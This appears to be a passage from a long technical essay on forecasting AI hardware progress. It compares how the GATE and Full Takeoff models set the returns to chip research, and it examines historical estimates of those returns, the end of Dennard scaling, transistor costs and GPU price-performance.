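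In the frozen-budget formula, spending and time appear only through the product E^λ × t, so multiplying the budget by ten has the same effect as multiplying the time by 10^λ. Ten years at ten times the budget would produce as much progress as 13.8 years at the ordinary budget if λ = 0.14, or 25 years if λ = 0.4. I find it hard to see how anyone could be confident about which value is nearer the truth, since no chip industry has ever had its research budget suddenly multiplied by ten.

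### The Full Takeoff Model's version

When spending changes from year to year, the derivation still works, except that E^λ × t becomes a sum of each year's E^λ. Call that running total K, and let it include all the research done before the start. The solution is then:

H = H₀ × (K / K₀)^(1/φ)

Hardware efficiency is a power of accumulated research, K, as in the research rule from the comparison with experience curves, but here each year's budget is raised to the power λ before it is added to the total. Spending a trillion dollars in a single year adds 1.38 times as much to K as an ordinary year does, whereas spreading the same trillion over ten years adds ten times as much as an ordinary year.

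K₀ equals 1 / (φ × g) years of research at today's rate, or about 47 years with the default values. The industry's early budgets were tiny, but with λ = 0.14, a year with a tenth of today's spending still counts for 72 percent of a present-day year, so the figure is less odd than it looks.

Davidson starts from the accumulated form. His rule in the *Takeoff speeds report* is that each time cumulative research input doubles, FLOP per dollar doubles a fixed number of times, and his central estimate of that number for chips is 5.2. In symbols, H = H₀ × (K / K₀)^5.2. Since K doubles 5.2 times more slowly than H, the growth rate of H works out as:

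growth rate of H = constant × H^(−1/5.2) × E

This is GATE's equation with λ = 1 and φ = 1/5.2, or 0.19. A footnote extends the rule to smaller values of λ by summing E^λ instead of E, which gives the two models the same equation. Davidson follows the older convention for φ, so his 1 − φ is GATE's φ.

GATE counts money as the research input, while the Full Takeoff Model counts the combined work of people, equipment and AI systems, so AI can do a growing share of the work. The Full Takeoff Model also shrinks the exponent of 5.2 as chips approach physical limits, while GATE multiplies the growth rate by a separate factor.

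The difference in constants matters more than any of this. Davidson guesses that real spending on chip research might grow at 17 percent a year once investors recognise what AI could do. With returns of 5.2, the long-run rule then gives 88 percent annual growth in FLOP per dollar, a doubling roughly every nine months. With GATE's 1.8, growth is 31 percent, barely faster than today. Davidson warns that the faster rate would take more than ten years to arrive, because a large stock of past research grows slowly at first even when the yearly budget is rising quickly.

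### Returns of 5.2 or 1.8

The two models have different values of r, even though GATE takes its figure from Davidson. The difference comes from how Epoch AI sets the two exponents.

For λ, *GATE* begins with 0.4, an estimate of how progress on the chess program Stockfish responded to human labour. (Epoch AI's own summary of the chess study describes the input as the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes, so even the link to labour is loose.) GATE's equation needs an exponent for money, and money does not turn into labour one for one. Epoch AI assumes that a 1 percent rise in the budget produces only a 0.35 percent rise in research labour, and multiplies:

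λ = 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

For φ, Epoch AI takes Davidson's returns of 5.2 and works backwards from r = λ / φ. But here it uses the exponent for labour:

φ = 0.4 / 5.2 = 0.0769

The model then runs with λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.0769, a ratio of 1.8. A reader who sees 5.2 quoted in the appendix could easily assume that the simulation uses it, since nothing there points out the difference.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the 5.2 measures. If it means that 1 percent more researchers eventually give 5.2 percent more efficiency, the procedure is right. A 1 percent larger budget buys 0.35 percent more research labour, which gives 0.35 × 5.2, or 1.8 percent, more efficiency. If the 5.2 is instead the response to a 1 percent increase in spending, GATE applies the discount twice, because the historical figures already reflect any tendency for labour to grow more slowly than spending.

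In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson divided the growth of FLOP per dollar by the growth of cumulative inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research. His 5.2 is a return per dollar, so GATE's default is inconsistent with its source. He also notes, when discussing software, that anyone who lowers λ must raise the exponent on accumulated research, because the historical data determine only the product of the two. In GATE's notation, a lower λ calls for a lower φ.

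A modeller could restore the ratio of 5.2 by changing either exponent. The table shows how each choice changes the examples above, again with initial growth of 27.5 percent and no ceiling.

| λ | φ | Returns, λ / φ | Ten-year gain, constant spending | Ten-year gain, tenfold spending | Spending growth needed to sustain 27.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.0769 | 1.8 | 12-fold | 28-fold | 15% a year |
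| 0.14 | 0.0269 | 5.2 | 14-fold | 37-fold | 5% a year |
| 0.40 | 0.0769 | 5.2 | 12-fold | 250-fold | 5% a year |

Lowering φ to 0.0269 seems the better fix. The factor of 0.35 is a judgement about what happens when funding grows faster than universities can train engineers, and higher long-run returns alone are no reason to abandon it. Raising λ to 0.4 would also restore the long-run returns, but it assumes that chip research can absorb a sudden increase in funding far better than Epoch AI believes.

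With the lower φ, the correction makes little difference at first. Tenfold spending for ten years gives a 37-fold gain instead of a 28-fold one. After thirty years, the gain would be about 21,000-fold instead of 3,600-fold, so the double discount matters mainly to people who expect full automation to be decades away.

GATE's value for φ might still be roughly right, though not because of the calculation in its appendix. The division that produced 5.2 treats progress over the period as steady. If chip progress was slowing while research budgets grew, fishing out would account for part of the slowdown, and a higher φ would fit the record better.

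Using the lower φ in GATE also requires reducing θ from 0.192 to about 0.024. With the old θ, simulated hardware efficiency would start out growing at more than 200 percent a year.

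## Estimating the returns to chip research from history

GATE and the Full Takeoff Model both use Davidson's estimate of 5.2 for the returns to research. Economists produce such estimates by comparing how fast chips improved with how fast the research behind them grew. The result depends on which improvement they measure and whose research they count, and reasonable choices give values for chips from about 4 to 7.

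### One growth rate divided by another

According to the long-run rule, hardware efficiency grows r times as fast as research input. Turned round, the rule gives an estimate:

r = growth rate of output / growth rate of research input

An economist first picks a measure of output, such as transistors per chip or FLOP per dollar. The input is usually the combined research budget of a group of firms, converted into comparable units because a dollar bought more research in 1971 than in 2014. The economist then averages both growth rates over the same period and divides output growth by input growth to get r. If FLOP per dollar grew by 30 percent a year while research grew by 6 percent, r is 5.

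*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of the available methods, calls this the "naive method" and recommends it only for rough calculations. Davidson used it, and the best-known study of Moore's law used a similar method.

### Moore's law since 1971

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) test an assumption in many growth models, that a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If the assumption holds, research productivity stays constant.

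The paper measures output as the number of transistors on a processor chip, which doubled about every two years, or grew 35 percent a year. It treats this rate as constant from 1971 onwards instead of measuring it year by year, on the grounds that any slowdown would only strengthen its conclusion.

To measure research input, Bloom and colleagues collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment worldwide. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also do research unrelated to chips, so the team estimated the relevant part of each one's budget from the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. They then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers, even though laboratories also buy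 equipment and materials.

Dividing research spending by wages stops a general pay rise from looking like more research. It also gives less weight to less talented recruits, if firms pay them less. But as more people go to university, the average graduate may become less able, and the wage series would then understate how much good researchers' pay has risen. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with national income per person instead of graduate wages and got similar results.

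Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip density grew no faster at the end of that period than at the beginning, so research productivity fell by the same factor. This is a decline of 6.8 percent a year, which halves productivity about every ten years. The journal version of their paper (2020) also reports that research effort rose more than 18-fold.

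Bloom and colleagues also tried other ways of counting research. The last column of the table gives the implied r, which is 35 percent divided by each growth rate.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
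| Broad, with the same firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The broad count includes everything that specialist chip firms spend on research. The narrow count multiplies each firm's research budget by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors. That share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010 for Intel, so the narrow count excludes most of Intel's recent research. Some of that research probably went into processor design, which does little to increase the number of transistors on a chip but can greatly increase FLOP per dollar.

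The figure for Intel alone is misleading. In 1971 the company did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research, so most of the 347-fold increase in its research reflects Intel's rise within the industry. An estimate based on Nvidia would have the same problem. The *Takeoff speeds report* finds that Nvidia's real research spending grew by 14 percent a year from 2005 to 2021. Dividing the 28 percent growth in GPU price-performance by that figure gives returns of 2, but Nvidia's chips also depend on research at TSMC and ASML.

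### Falling productivity with high returns

Bloom and colleagues find that chips have some of the highest returns to research of anything they studied, even though research productivity for chips falls by 7 percent a year. In their equation, λ is 1 and research productivity falls at φ times the growth rate of output. For chips, output grows by 35 percent a year, so φ is 7 / 35, or 0.2, and r is 5. For the American economy as a whole, productivity grows by only about 1.5 percent a year while research productivity falls by about 5 percent, so φ is above 3 and r is about 0.3. (A replication by Epoch AI gives a median r of 0.25.) Most of Bloom and colleagues' estimates of φ for crop yields are between 2.5 and 7.

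Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. In the wider economy, productivity growing at 1.5 percent a year doubles in about 46 years. Research effort has to double every 13 years to keep that growth steady, so each doubling of productivity takes more than ten times as many researchers as the last. Chip research became harder quickly because density doubled so many times.

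Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms kept hiring more researchers because computing is useful in almost every industry, so demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify the cost.

Whether research productivity has fallen also depends on how one counts ideas. Bloom and colleagues count equal percentage improvements as equal amounts of progress, and concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If progress is counted in transistors instead, productivity has risen. The number added to a chip each year rose about three-million-fold, so the number added per researcher rose well over 100,000-fold.

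### What firms earn from research

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, they object to using total factor productivity to measure innovation. This objection is a serious problem for the economy-wide estimate, but not for an estimate based on transistor counts.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) raise a different objection in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. Bloom and colleagues find that research at private firms becomes 8 to 10 percent less productive every year. If so, managers should have noticed and cut their budgets, but real research spending in the United States has grown. Using Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, Ando and colleagues estimate how much a firm's output rises with its stock of past research. They find that the return on an additional dollar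 of research has roughly doubled since the 1970s, whether they assume that 10 percent or 30 percent of the stock becomes obsolete each year.

The two findings can both be true because one concerns a firm's earnings and the other concerns percentage improvements per researcher. A 1 percent better chip is worth far more in an industry with sales of $550 billion a year than it was in 1971, so a firm can profit from research that yields smaller percentage gains. A firm can also profit by taking customers from a rival, which does not increase the industry's total. Ando and colleagues think this explains much of their result. In their view, research has become better at producing useful ideas, but each idea makes competitors' products obsolete sooner.

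Their study covers manufacturing as a whole, so it gives no separate value of r for chips. But Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have moved towards "defensive" research that protects their market position. If chipmakers did this, the research that improves chips grew more slowly than total budgets, and its returns are higher than the estimated 5.

### Where 5.2 comes from

Davidson took his spending data from Bloom and colleagues, using a narrow count that includes equipment makers, and extended the series beyond 2015 at its recent growth rate. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, he adjusted the budgets for general inflation instead of wages, so his input measures real spending rather than the number of researchers. He then added up spending across years, as his version of the research equation requires.

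For output he read off three values of FLOP per dollar from Cotra's report, for 1970, 2008 and 2018, and took a separate growth rate for GPUs from Epoch AI. He made four estimates:

| Period | r | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| GPUs only, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

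Davidson chose the GPU figure as his central estimate of today's returns. He thinks the true value could be higher if chips match their long-run record again, or lower if research has become less effective since 2008–2018.

His 5.2 is almost the same as the 5.1 implied by the baseline of Bloom and colleagues, but the agreement is largely a coincidence. They divided the growth of transistors from 1971 to 2014 by the growth of yearly, wage-adjusted research spending, whereas he divided the growth of GPU FLOP per dollar from 2006 by the growth of cumulative, inflation-adjusted research spending. For a period close to theirs, his method gives 6.7. The two estimates also aren't independent, since both use the same spending data.

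### An error of two percentage points

Because input growth is a small number in the denominator, a small error in it has a large effect on r. Suppose that GPU price-performance grew by 28 percent a year, but that cumulative research really grew 2 percentage points faster or slower than Davidson's 5.4 percent:

- at 3.4 percent, r = 28 / 3.4 = 8.2
- at 5.4 percent, r = 28 / 5.4 = 5.2
- at 7.4 percent, r = 28 / 7.4 = 3.8

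An error of this size is quite possible. Bloom and colleagues' estimates of growth in research effort range from 4.8 to 7.6 percent a year depending on the measure, even excluding the Intel-only figures. If graduates' wages rose 1 percentage point faster than other prices, switching Davidson's data to a wage deflator would lower input growth to 4.4 percent and raise r to 6.4. Errors in measuring output matter less. Across Epoch AI's confidence interval for the doubling time of GPU price-performance, r varies only from about 4.7 to 5.7.

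None of this affects a forecast in which research keeps growing as before. A forecaster who underestimates past input growth will overestimate r, but will then multiply it by the same underestimated growth rate and still predict 28 percent.

The error makes the historical estimate least reliable when research speeds up, which is the scenario forecasters need it for. Davidson guesses that cumulative research would eventually grow by 17 percent a year in an AI boom. At that rate, returns of 3.8 imply that FLOP per dollar doubles every 13 months, while returns of 8.2 imply that it doubles every 6 months.

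### Three unknowns and one ratio

The research equation has three constants, λ, φ and θ, so a single ratio of two growth rates is not enough to determine them all. Erdil and colleagues calculate that finding all three requires output measurements from at least four dates, even if the data contain no random variation, and more if they do. The long series in the *Takeoff speeds report* has three dates. Bloom and colleagues assume a constant rate of output growth, so their data cannot show how progress responds when research speeds up or slows down.

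The missing information would not affect r if research had always grown at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 but also tried 0.75. With the lower value, the 18-fold rise in research effort counts as only a 9-fold rise, and φ falls from 0.2 to 0.15. But λ / φ is still about 5, because λ and φ fall by the same proportion.

Spending on chip research has not grown at a steady rate, however. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, it once grew by about 10 percent a year and more recently by about 4 percent. A hypothetical industry shows how this affects the estimate. Its yearly research spending grew by 10 percent a year for a very long time and then by 4 percent a year for sixteen years, during which its chips improved by 28 percent a year. Dividing the chips' rate of improvement by the recent growth rate of yearly spending gives returns of 28 / 4, or 7. Fitting the research equation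 to the same history gives 3.8 if λ is 1, and 3.0 if λ is 0.14.

The simple ratio is too high because progress in those sixteen years still benefits from the earlier, faster growth of research. When λ is small, the research stock adjusts more slowly and the benefit lasts longer. Erdil and colleagues show that when input growth varies, dividing by the growth of yearly inputs works well only if λ is large. Davidson's use of cumulative research corrects for this if λ is 1, but not if λ is lower.

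This affects the correction to GATE suggested earlier, which combined λ = 0.14 with returns of 5.2. In the imaginary industry, lowering λ from 1 to 0.14 reduces r by about a fifth. A similar adjustment would lower Davidson's estimate to about 4 and raise φ from 0.027 to about 0.034. The adjustment is rough, since the real history of research budgets is less tidy, but it leaves the returns well above GATE's 1.8.

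### Did the research cause the progress?

Estimating r by dividing growth rates assumes that research caused the improvement. Sahal's observation implies that cumulative production would also fit the record, and attributing all the gains to research could overstate r by a factor of up to 1.6.

Erdil and colleagues propose that a model using any measure of research input should, at a minimum, fit the data significantly better than one with λ = 0, in which research has no effect. They report that measures of research often fail this test. The test can't be applied to a ratio of two averages, because any two series that both grew will produce a positive r.

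The test would be hard to pass for chips even if research caused all the progress. Bloom and colleagues note that firms' research programmes often aim to double transistor density. If managers budget whatever they expect the next doubling to require, spending will rise as the work gets harder while output grows at the same rate. The effect of research then hardly shows in the data, although progress would have slowed without the extra spending. The survey's best data come from a chess program whose developers recorded their tests and the resulting gains as they went along. Nothing so detailed exists for chip research across the whole industry.

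### Research that nobody counted

Bloom and colleagues collected the research budgets of chip firms and equipment makers, but not those of universities, government laboratories or materials suppliers. Leaving these out does not affect the estimate of r if their research grew at the same rate as the rest, because r depends on the growth of research, not its amount.

Suppose that firms accounted for half of all relevant research in 2006, and that their cumulative research then grew by 5.4 percent a year while the rest grew by 2 percent. Over sixteen years the total would have grown by 3.9 percent a year, and r would be about 7 instead of 5.2. If the uncounted research had grown faster than 5.4 percent a year, r would be lower than 5.2.

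Bloom and colleagues argue that discoveries from other fields, such as materials science, do not threaten their finding that chip research became less productive, because outside help would make the research look more productive than it was. This argument supports their finding, but a forecast still has to account for those discoveries. If chips improved partly because other sciences were advancing, multiplying the budgets of chip firms alone will produce less progress than the historical r suggests.

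The bigger concern is that research may be missing from the early years, which would exaggerate the growth of the input and make the estimate of r too low. The data therefore deliberately include firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, which were important in 1971 but later became less prominent.

Bloom and colleagues left out some other industries because they could not find a suitable measure of research input. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, they explain that generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all helped lower the price of light, and that they did not know how to construct a series covering all the relevant research. FLOP per dollar has a milder version of this problem because it depends on processor design as well as transistor size. Davidson uses FLOP per dollar as his output, but his narrow count of semiconductor patents is a better match for progress in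 transistors.

Changes in the supply of researchers can also distort measures of research input. When an industry is already large, extra money may raise the price of research as well as its quantity. Dividing spending by graduate wages removes part of this effect, but Erdil and colleagues warn that it may not be enough, since the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one at the same pay. A change in patent law can alter patent shares without any change in what engineers do.

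### Delays between research and chips

Both estimates also compare research and progress over the same years, although new chips rely on earlier research. This delay would not matter if research had grown at a constant rate. But research growth has slowed, so the research behind recent chips probably grew faster than research did in the years those chips went on sale, and so estimates that ignore the delay overstate r.

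In Davidson's table, cumulative research grew by 8.5 percent a year up to 2008 and by 5.4 percent a year afterwards. If the research behind the GPUs of 2006 to 2022 took place several years earlier, and cumulative research was then growing by 7 percent a year, the estimated returns would be 4 instead of 5.2.

### Have the returns stayed the same?

A forecast based on historical returns also assumes that r will stay constant, or at least change predictably. Davidson's table allows a rough check. If r had stayed at the 7.1 he finds for 1970–2008, the slower growth of research after 2008 would have reduced the growth of FLOP per dollar from 61 to 38 percent a year, but it fell to 23 percent. The slowdown in research therefore explains only about three fifths of the slowdown in FLOP per dollar.

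Errors in the data may explain part of the remainder. The estimate for 2008–2018 rests on only two values of FLOP per dollar, and GPUs, which are more relevant to AI, improved by 28 percent a year over a similar period. But even that is below the 38 percent expected under constant returns. Delays between research and better chips make the shortfall harder to explain, because chips would still have been benefiting from the faster research growth of earlier years.

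In both models, progress slows as chips approach their physical limits. But if returns have already fallen from 7 to between 4 and 5 while chips are still far from those limits, GATE's constant exponents will not capture part of the slowdown. A forecaster who uses the long-run average would then overestimate the gains from the next increase in research spending.

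## Whether chip progress is already getting harder

Slower growth in research explains only part of the slowdown in FLOP per dollar after 2008. Engineers can trace some of the rest to the mid-2000s, when manufacturers could no longer make transistors faster without making chips hotter. Some people in the industry think that transistors also stopped getting cheaper a few years later. AI chips have still improved quickly since then, partly through changes that designers can make only once or twice. This history matters for the fishing-out exponent, φ, because in GATE's equation research gets harder smoothly as efficiency rises.

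### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effects of shrinking every part of a transistor in the same proportion and lowering the voltage to match. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Multiplying that energy by the number of switches per second gives the transistor's power, which turns into heat.

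Each new generation of chips typically cut lengths to 0.7 times their previous size. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value one generation earlier, first with voltage falling, as in Dennard scaling, and then with voltage fixed.

| Quantity | Voltage falls | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Length and width | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Area | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 |
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
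| Switches per second | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

When voltage falls, each transistor's power shrinks in proportion to its area, so a chip with twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as fast, runs no hotter. Each generation therefore gave buyers about 2.9 times as much switching from the same area and electricity.

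This stopped because voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage, and designers have to lower the threshold along with the supply voltage, or the transistor becomes slow. But each tenth of a volt taken off the threshold lets very roughly ten times as much current leak through when the transistor is off. By the mid-2000s leakage produced a large share of a chip's heat, and manufacturers kept the supply at around one volt. Shrinking transistors and speeding them up as before would have doubled the heat per square millimetre with each generation, so makers of desktop processors stopped raising clock speeds at 3 to 4 billion cycles per second.

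A 1.4-fold gain in clock speed every two years adds about 18 percentage points to annual growth. In Davidson's figures, slower research growth leaves about 15 points of the slowdown after 2008 unexplained, and the end of clock-speed gains would cause a loss of about that size. The match is approximate, but it suggests that part of the slowdown came from a physical effect that set in at a particular voltage.

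Smaller transistors still helped, but by less than before. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS, 2016) projected that each generation from 2015 to 2030 would use 36 percent less energy per switch, compared with 66 percent under Dennard's rule. At fixed power, that allows about 1.6 times as much switching per generation instead of 2.9 times. Circuits would become 22 percent faster if the wires between transistors are ignored, but only 9 percent faster with tightly packed wiring.

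### How designers used the extra transistors

Designers kept getting more transistors but could no longer keep running them faster, so they first put several processors, or cores, on one chip. This helps only if a program can divide its work between the cores. A neural network's work divides very well because most of its arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), and thousands of those multiplications do not depend on one another. AI developers adopted GPUs because they already had many simple cores for drawing images.

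Nvidia then added circuits that only multiply matrices. An ordinary core uses much of its energy to fetch and interpret instructions. A matrix unit performs a block of multiplications for each instruction, so more of the chip's transistors and power go into arithmetic. The electronics site ALLPCB estimates from limited data that 16-bit matrix units are about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

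Some of that tenfold gain comes from using shorter numbers. Numbers with fewer bits (binary digits) need smaller circuits and less memory. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors, so developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8, and the newest chips also support 4. Each halving roughly doubles the speed. *Chip Specifications*, from the AI hardware testing firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. However, developers need time to adapt their software, and Epoch AI finds that new number formats took three to four years to come into wide use.

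Advanced packaging joins several pieces of silicon, called dies, so closely that they work almost as one chip. The machines that print circuits can expose only about 850 square millimetres at a time, and large GPUs have reached that limit. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, therefore puts two large dies in each GPU. Manufacturers also place stacks of memory beside the processor or on top of it.

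### The cost of a transistor

None of these techniques makes a transistor cheaper. JEITA (2004), a report from Japan's electronics industry association, gives the manufacturing cost of a transistor as the cost of processing an area of silicon divided by the number of transistors in that area. If a new generation doubles that number and the processing cost stays the same, each transistor costs half as much. If the processing cost rises by 40 percent, each transistor costs 30 percent less, and if it doubles, the cost per transistor stays the same.

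*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) puts the average fall in the manufacturing cost of a transistor at 20 to 30 percent a year "while it lasted".

Many in the industry think transistors kept getting cheaper until the 28-nanometre generation, which went into mass production in 2011. Design & Reuse's *We can still make transistors smaller but not cheaper* (2014) called 28 nanometres the last generation of Moore's law, after which the same product would usually cost more to make. EEJournal (2015) reported an analyst's forecast that transistors would cost more at 20 nanometres than at 28.

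Milind Shah of Google told the 2023 meeting of IEDM, a leading chip conference, that the cost per transistor had stayed flat in each generation since 28 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes his chart of the cost of 100 million transistors as flat or rising. It attributes this to expensive equipment, since a single machine for printing circuits can cost $200 million and a leading factory $20 billion to $30 billion. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* reports that 5- and 3-nanometre transistors cost slightly more than 28-nanometre ones on the same chart. If the old decline of 20 to 30 percent a year had continued from 2011 to 2023, transistors would have become between 15 and 72 times cheaper.

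Manufacturers have disputed claims that chip costs are rising. According to Cadence, which makes chip-design software, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM pointed out in a 2015 talk that all the graphs of rising costs came from one consultancy's report, which used a model instead of actual factory costs. Cadence also reports that Intel said its own costs were on track but kept the cost of its wafers secret. Without actual cost figures, outsiders can't check the consultancy's estimates or Intel's claim.

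Shah's chart is stronger evidence than the early forecasts because it covers generations that factories had actually built, and because Google is a large buyer of chips. But it does not establish what happened to manufacturing costs, because the price a buyer pays includes the factory's profit. The price per transistor could stay flat while the cost fell and the margin rose. Or-Bach, who publicised Shah's statement as confirmation of his own 2014 prediction, runs a company that develops stacked chips and benefits if people give up on shrinking transistors. On balance, the evidence favours a stall, or at least a much slower decline.

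### What price indexes measure

Economists also disagree about how chip prices have changed. In official American statistics, chip prices had almost stopped falling by the early 2010s, although new processors kept getting better. In a 2015 working paper, David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that the statistics were flawed. The journalist Virginia Postrel explains their case in *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a "matched model" index, which follows the listed price of each product over time and treats every new product as a separate item.

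Suppose a company sells a processor for $300 and two years later launches another that is twice as fast, also for $300. If neither price ever changes, the index does not fall, even though a dollar now buys twice as much speed. The index would capture this gain if the company cut the old chip's price to $150 when the new one launched, but a company with little competition may not do so. The usual alternative is a hedonic index, which estimates how much buyers pay for features such as speed and uses those estimates to compare old products with new ones.

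Better data would help settle the matter, but they are hard to find. In a 2017 talk, Flamm warned that measurement, which had improved around 2000, was getting worse again. He said that private data were deteriorating, probably because the industry had consolidated into fewer firms, and that American public data did not exist.

If Byrne, Oliner and Sichel are right, anyone who estimates φ from official prices will underestimate recent progress and overestimate how much harder research has become. They could be right even if transistors have stopped getting cheaper, because a dollar can buy more computation without buying more transistors if designers find ways to do more computation with each one.

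### AI chips before and after 2022

Hardware efficiency, H, depends on performance per dollar, and AI chips show no clear slowdown by that measure. Epoch AI's 2022 study of GPUs found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years among 26 models that researchers used for machine learning. The uncertainty was large (1.54 to 3.13 years), and Epoch AI suspected that part of this group's faster growth came from laboratories choosing better GPUs over time, not from better technology. Among the 57 models with the most FLOP per dollar in their release month, it doubled every 2.95 years, significantly more slowly than for GPUs as a whole. All these figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, so they leave out most of the gains from matrix units and shorter number formats.

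A series that Epoch AI published in 2026 covers the AI chips that customers bought from 2023 to 2025. It divides the total performance of the chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted money spent on them. Performance means operations per second times the number of bits in each number, so a chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits per number shows no gain. Performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. This is about 40 percent in the continuously compounded form that GATE uses, well above the 28 percent in the 2022 study.

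Growth was very uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024, the average dollar bought only about 6 percent more performance each year. Then Blackwell chips reached the market, and performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year. The twelve quarters therefore contain only one major change of generation, so a trend fitted to them depends heavily on when the next one arrives.

Nvidia's 2025 GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. That is a gain of 49 percent a year over nine years, the same rate as in the shorter comparison.

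### Dividing up a 37-fold gain

Nvidia's published specifications make it possible to split this gain into parts. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon. The GB300 has 208 billion on two dies totalling roughly 1,600 square millimetres.

| Source of the gain, P100 to GB300 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 5.2 |
| Area of silicon | 2.6 |
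| Operations per transistor, at equal number length | 15 |
| Shorter numbers, from 16 bits to 4 | 4 |
| All operations per second | about 800 |

The first three factors multiply to the 200-fold gain that Epoch AI reports, and its measure leaves out the fourth. Most of the fifteenfold gain per transistor comes from design, though a somewhat faster clock also contributes.

Transistor density is the most repeatable of these gains, but it grew by a factor of 5.2 in nine years, doubling every 3.8 years, which is far slower than Moore's law. Or-Bach notes that fast on-chip memory cells stopped shrinking at the 5-nanometre generation, so a smaller process now shrinks only part of a chip. If the cost per transistor has stalled, higher density saves energy and space but not money.

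Manufacturers can keep adding silicon to a package, but this raises its cost. If the cost per transistor had stayed flat, the GB300's silicon would cost almost 14 times as much as the P100's. The GB300's price is only 5.5 times as high, so silicon would have to have made up less than 40 percent of the P100's price, with the rest covering memory, packaging, design and Nvidia's profit.

Designers can halve the length of 4-bit numbers at most twice more before they reach a single bit, so shorter numbers can provide no more than another 4-fold gain, and networks may start to perform poorly before that limit. Performance per dollar rose about 150-fold from the P100 to the GB300, doubling every 1.25 years, if the 4-fold gain already made from shorter numbers is included. Without that gain, the doubling time is 1.7 years. GATE's starting value of 10^18 matches the H100's 16-bit speed, so a modeller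 who later counts 4-bit operations would be changing the definition of H partway through the forecast.

Huang's law has the same problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claims that GPUs become 25 times as powerful every five years, which implies a gain of about 330-fold over nine years. The GB300 falls short of this when chips are compared using numbers of the same length, but far exceeds it if calculations with shorter numbers count.

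Replacing ordinary cores with matrix units was also a one-time change, although designers can still improve the units and the software that feeds them. Halving the length of the numbers explains a factor of 2 in the tenfold gain that ALLPCB describes, which leaves about 5 for the new design. The comparison between the P100 and the GB300 includes this gain because the P100 had no matrix units. Without that factor of 5, performance per dollar would have risen about sevenfold in nine years, doubling every 3.1 years. The tenfold estimate is too rough to rely on, but the result is close to the doubling time of 2.95 years that Epoch AI found for the best GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic.

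### What FLOP per dollar leaves out

Prices include profit, which can change without any change in technology. Suppose a chip costs $25 to make and sells for $100. If competition forces the price down to $50, FLOP per dollar doubles even though the chip is the same. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, for example, the H100's performance per dollar rose by 25 percent between early 2023 and late 2025 because its price fell, both in dollars and relative to other prices. Growing profits have the opposite effect and can hide technical progress.

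Profits also complicate comparisons between companies. Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 in the same data. But Google builds the chip mainly for itself, so Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners as the price, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. An outside customer would probably have to pay Google more.

Memory is a bigger problem, because a chip can multiply numbers only as fast as it can fetch them. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives an example in which 20 H100s run a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the stored numbers that define it). For each token (a word or part of one), the chips spend 0.05 milliseconds on arithmetic and 27 milliseconds reading the parameters from memory. They use only about 0.2 percent of their arithmetic capacity, so doubling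 it would barely increase their speed. Companies use more of that capacity by serving many users at once, since one reading of the parameters can produce a token for every user, but each user may wait longer. Erdil (2025) calculates the best trade-off between speed and cost in *Inference economics of language models*, accounting for limits from arithmetic, memory, the network and delays.

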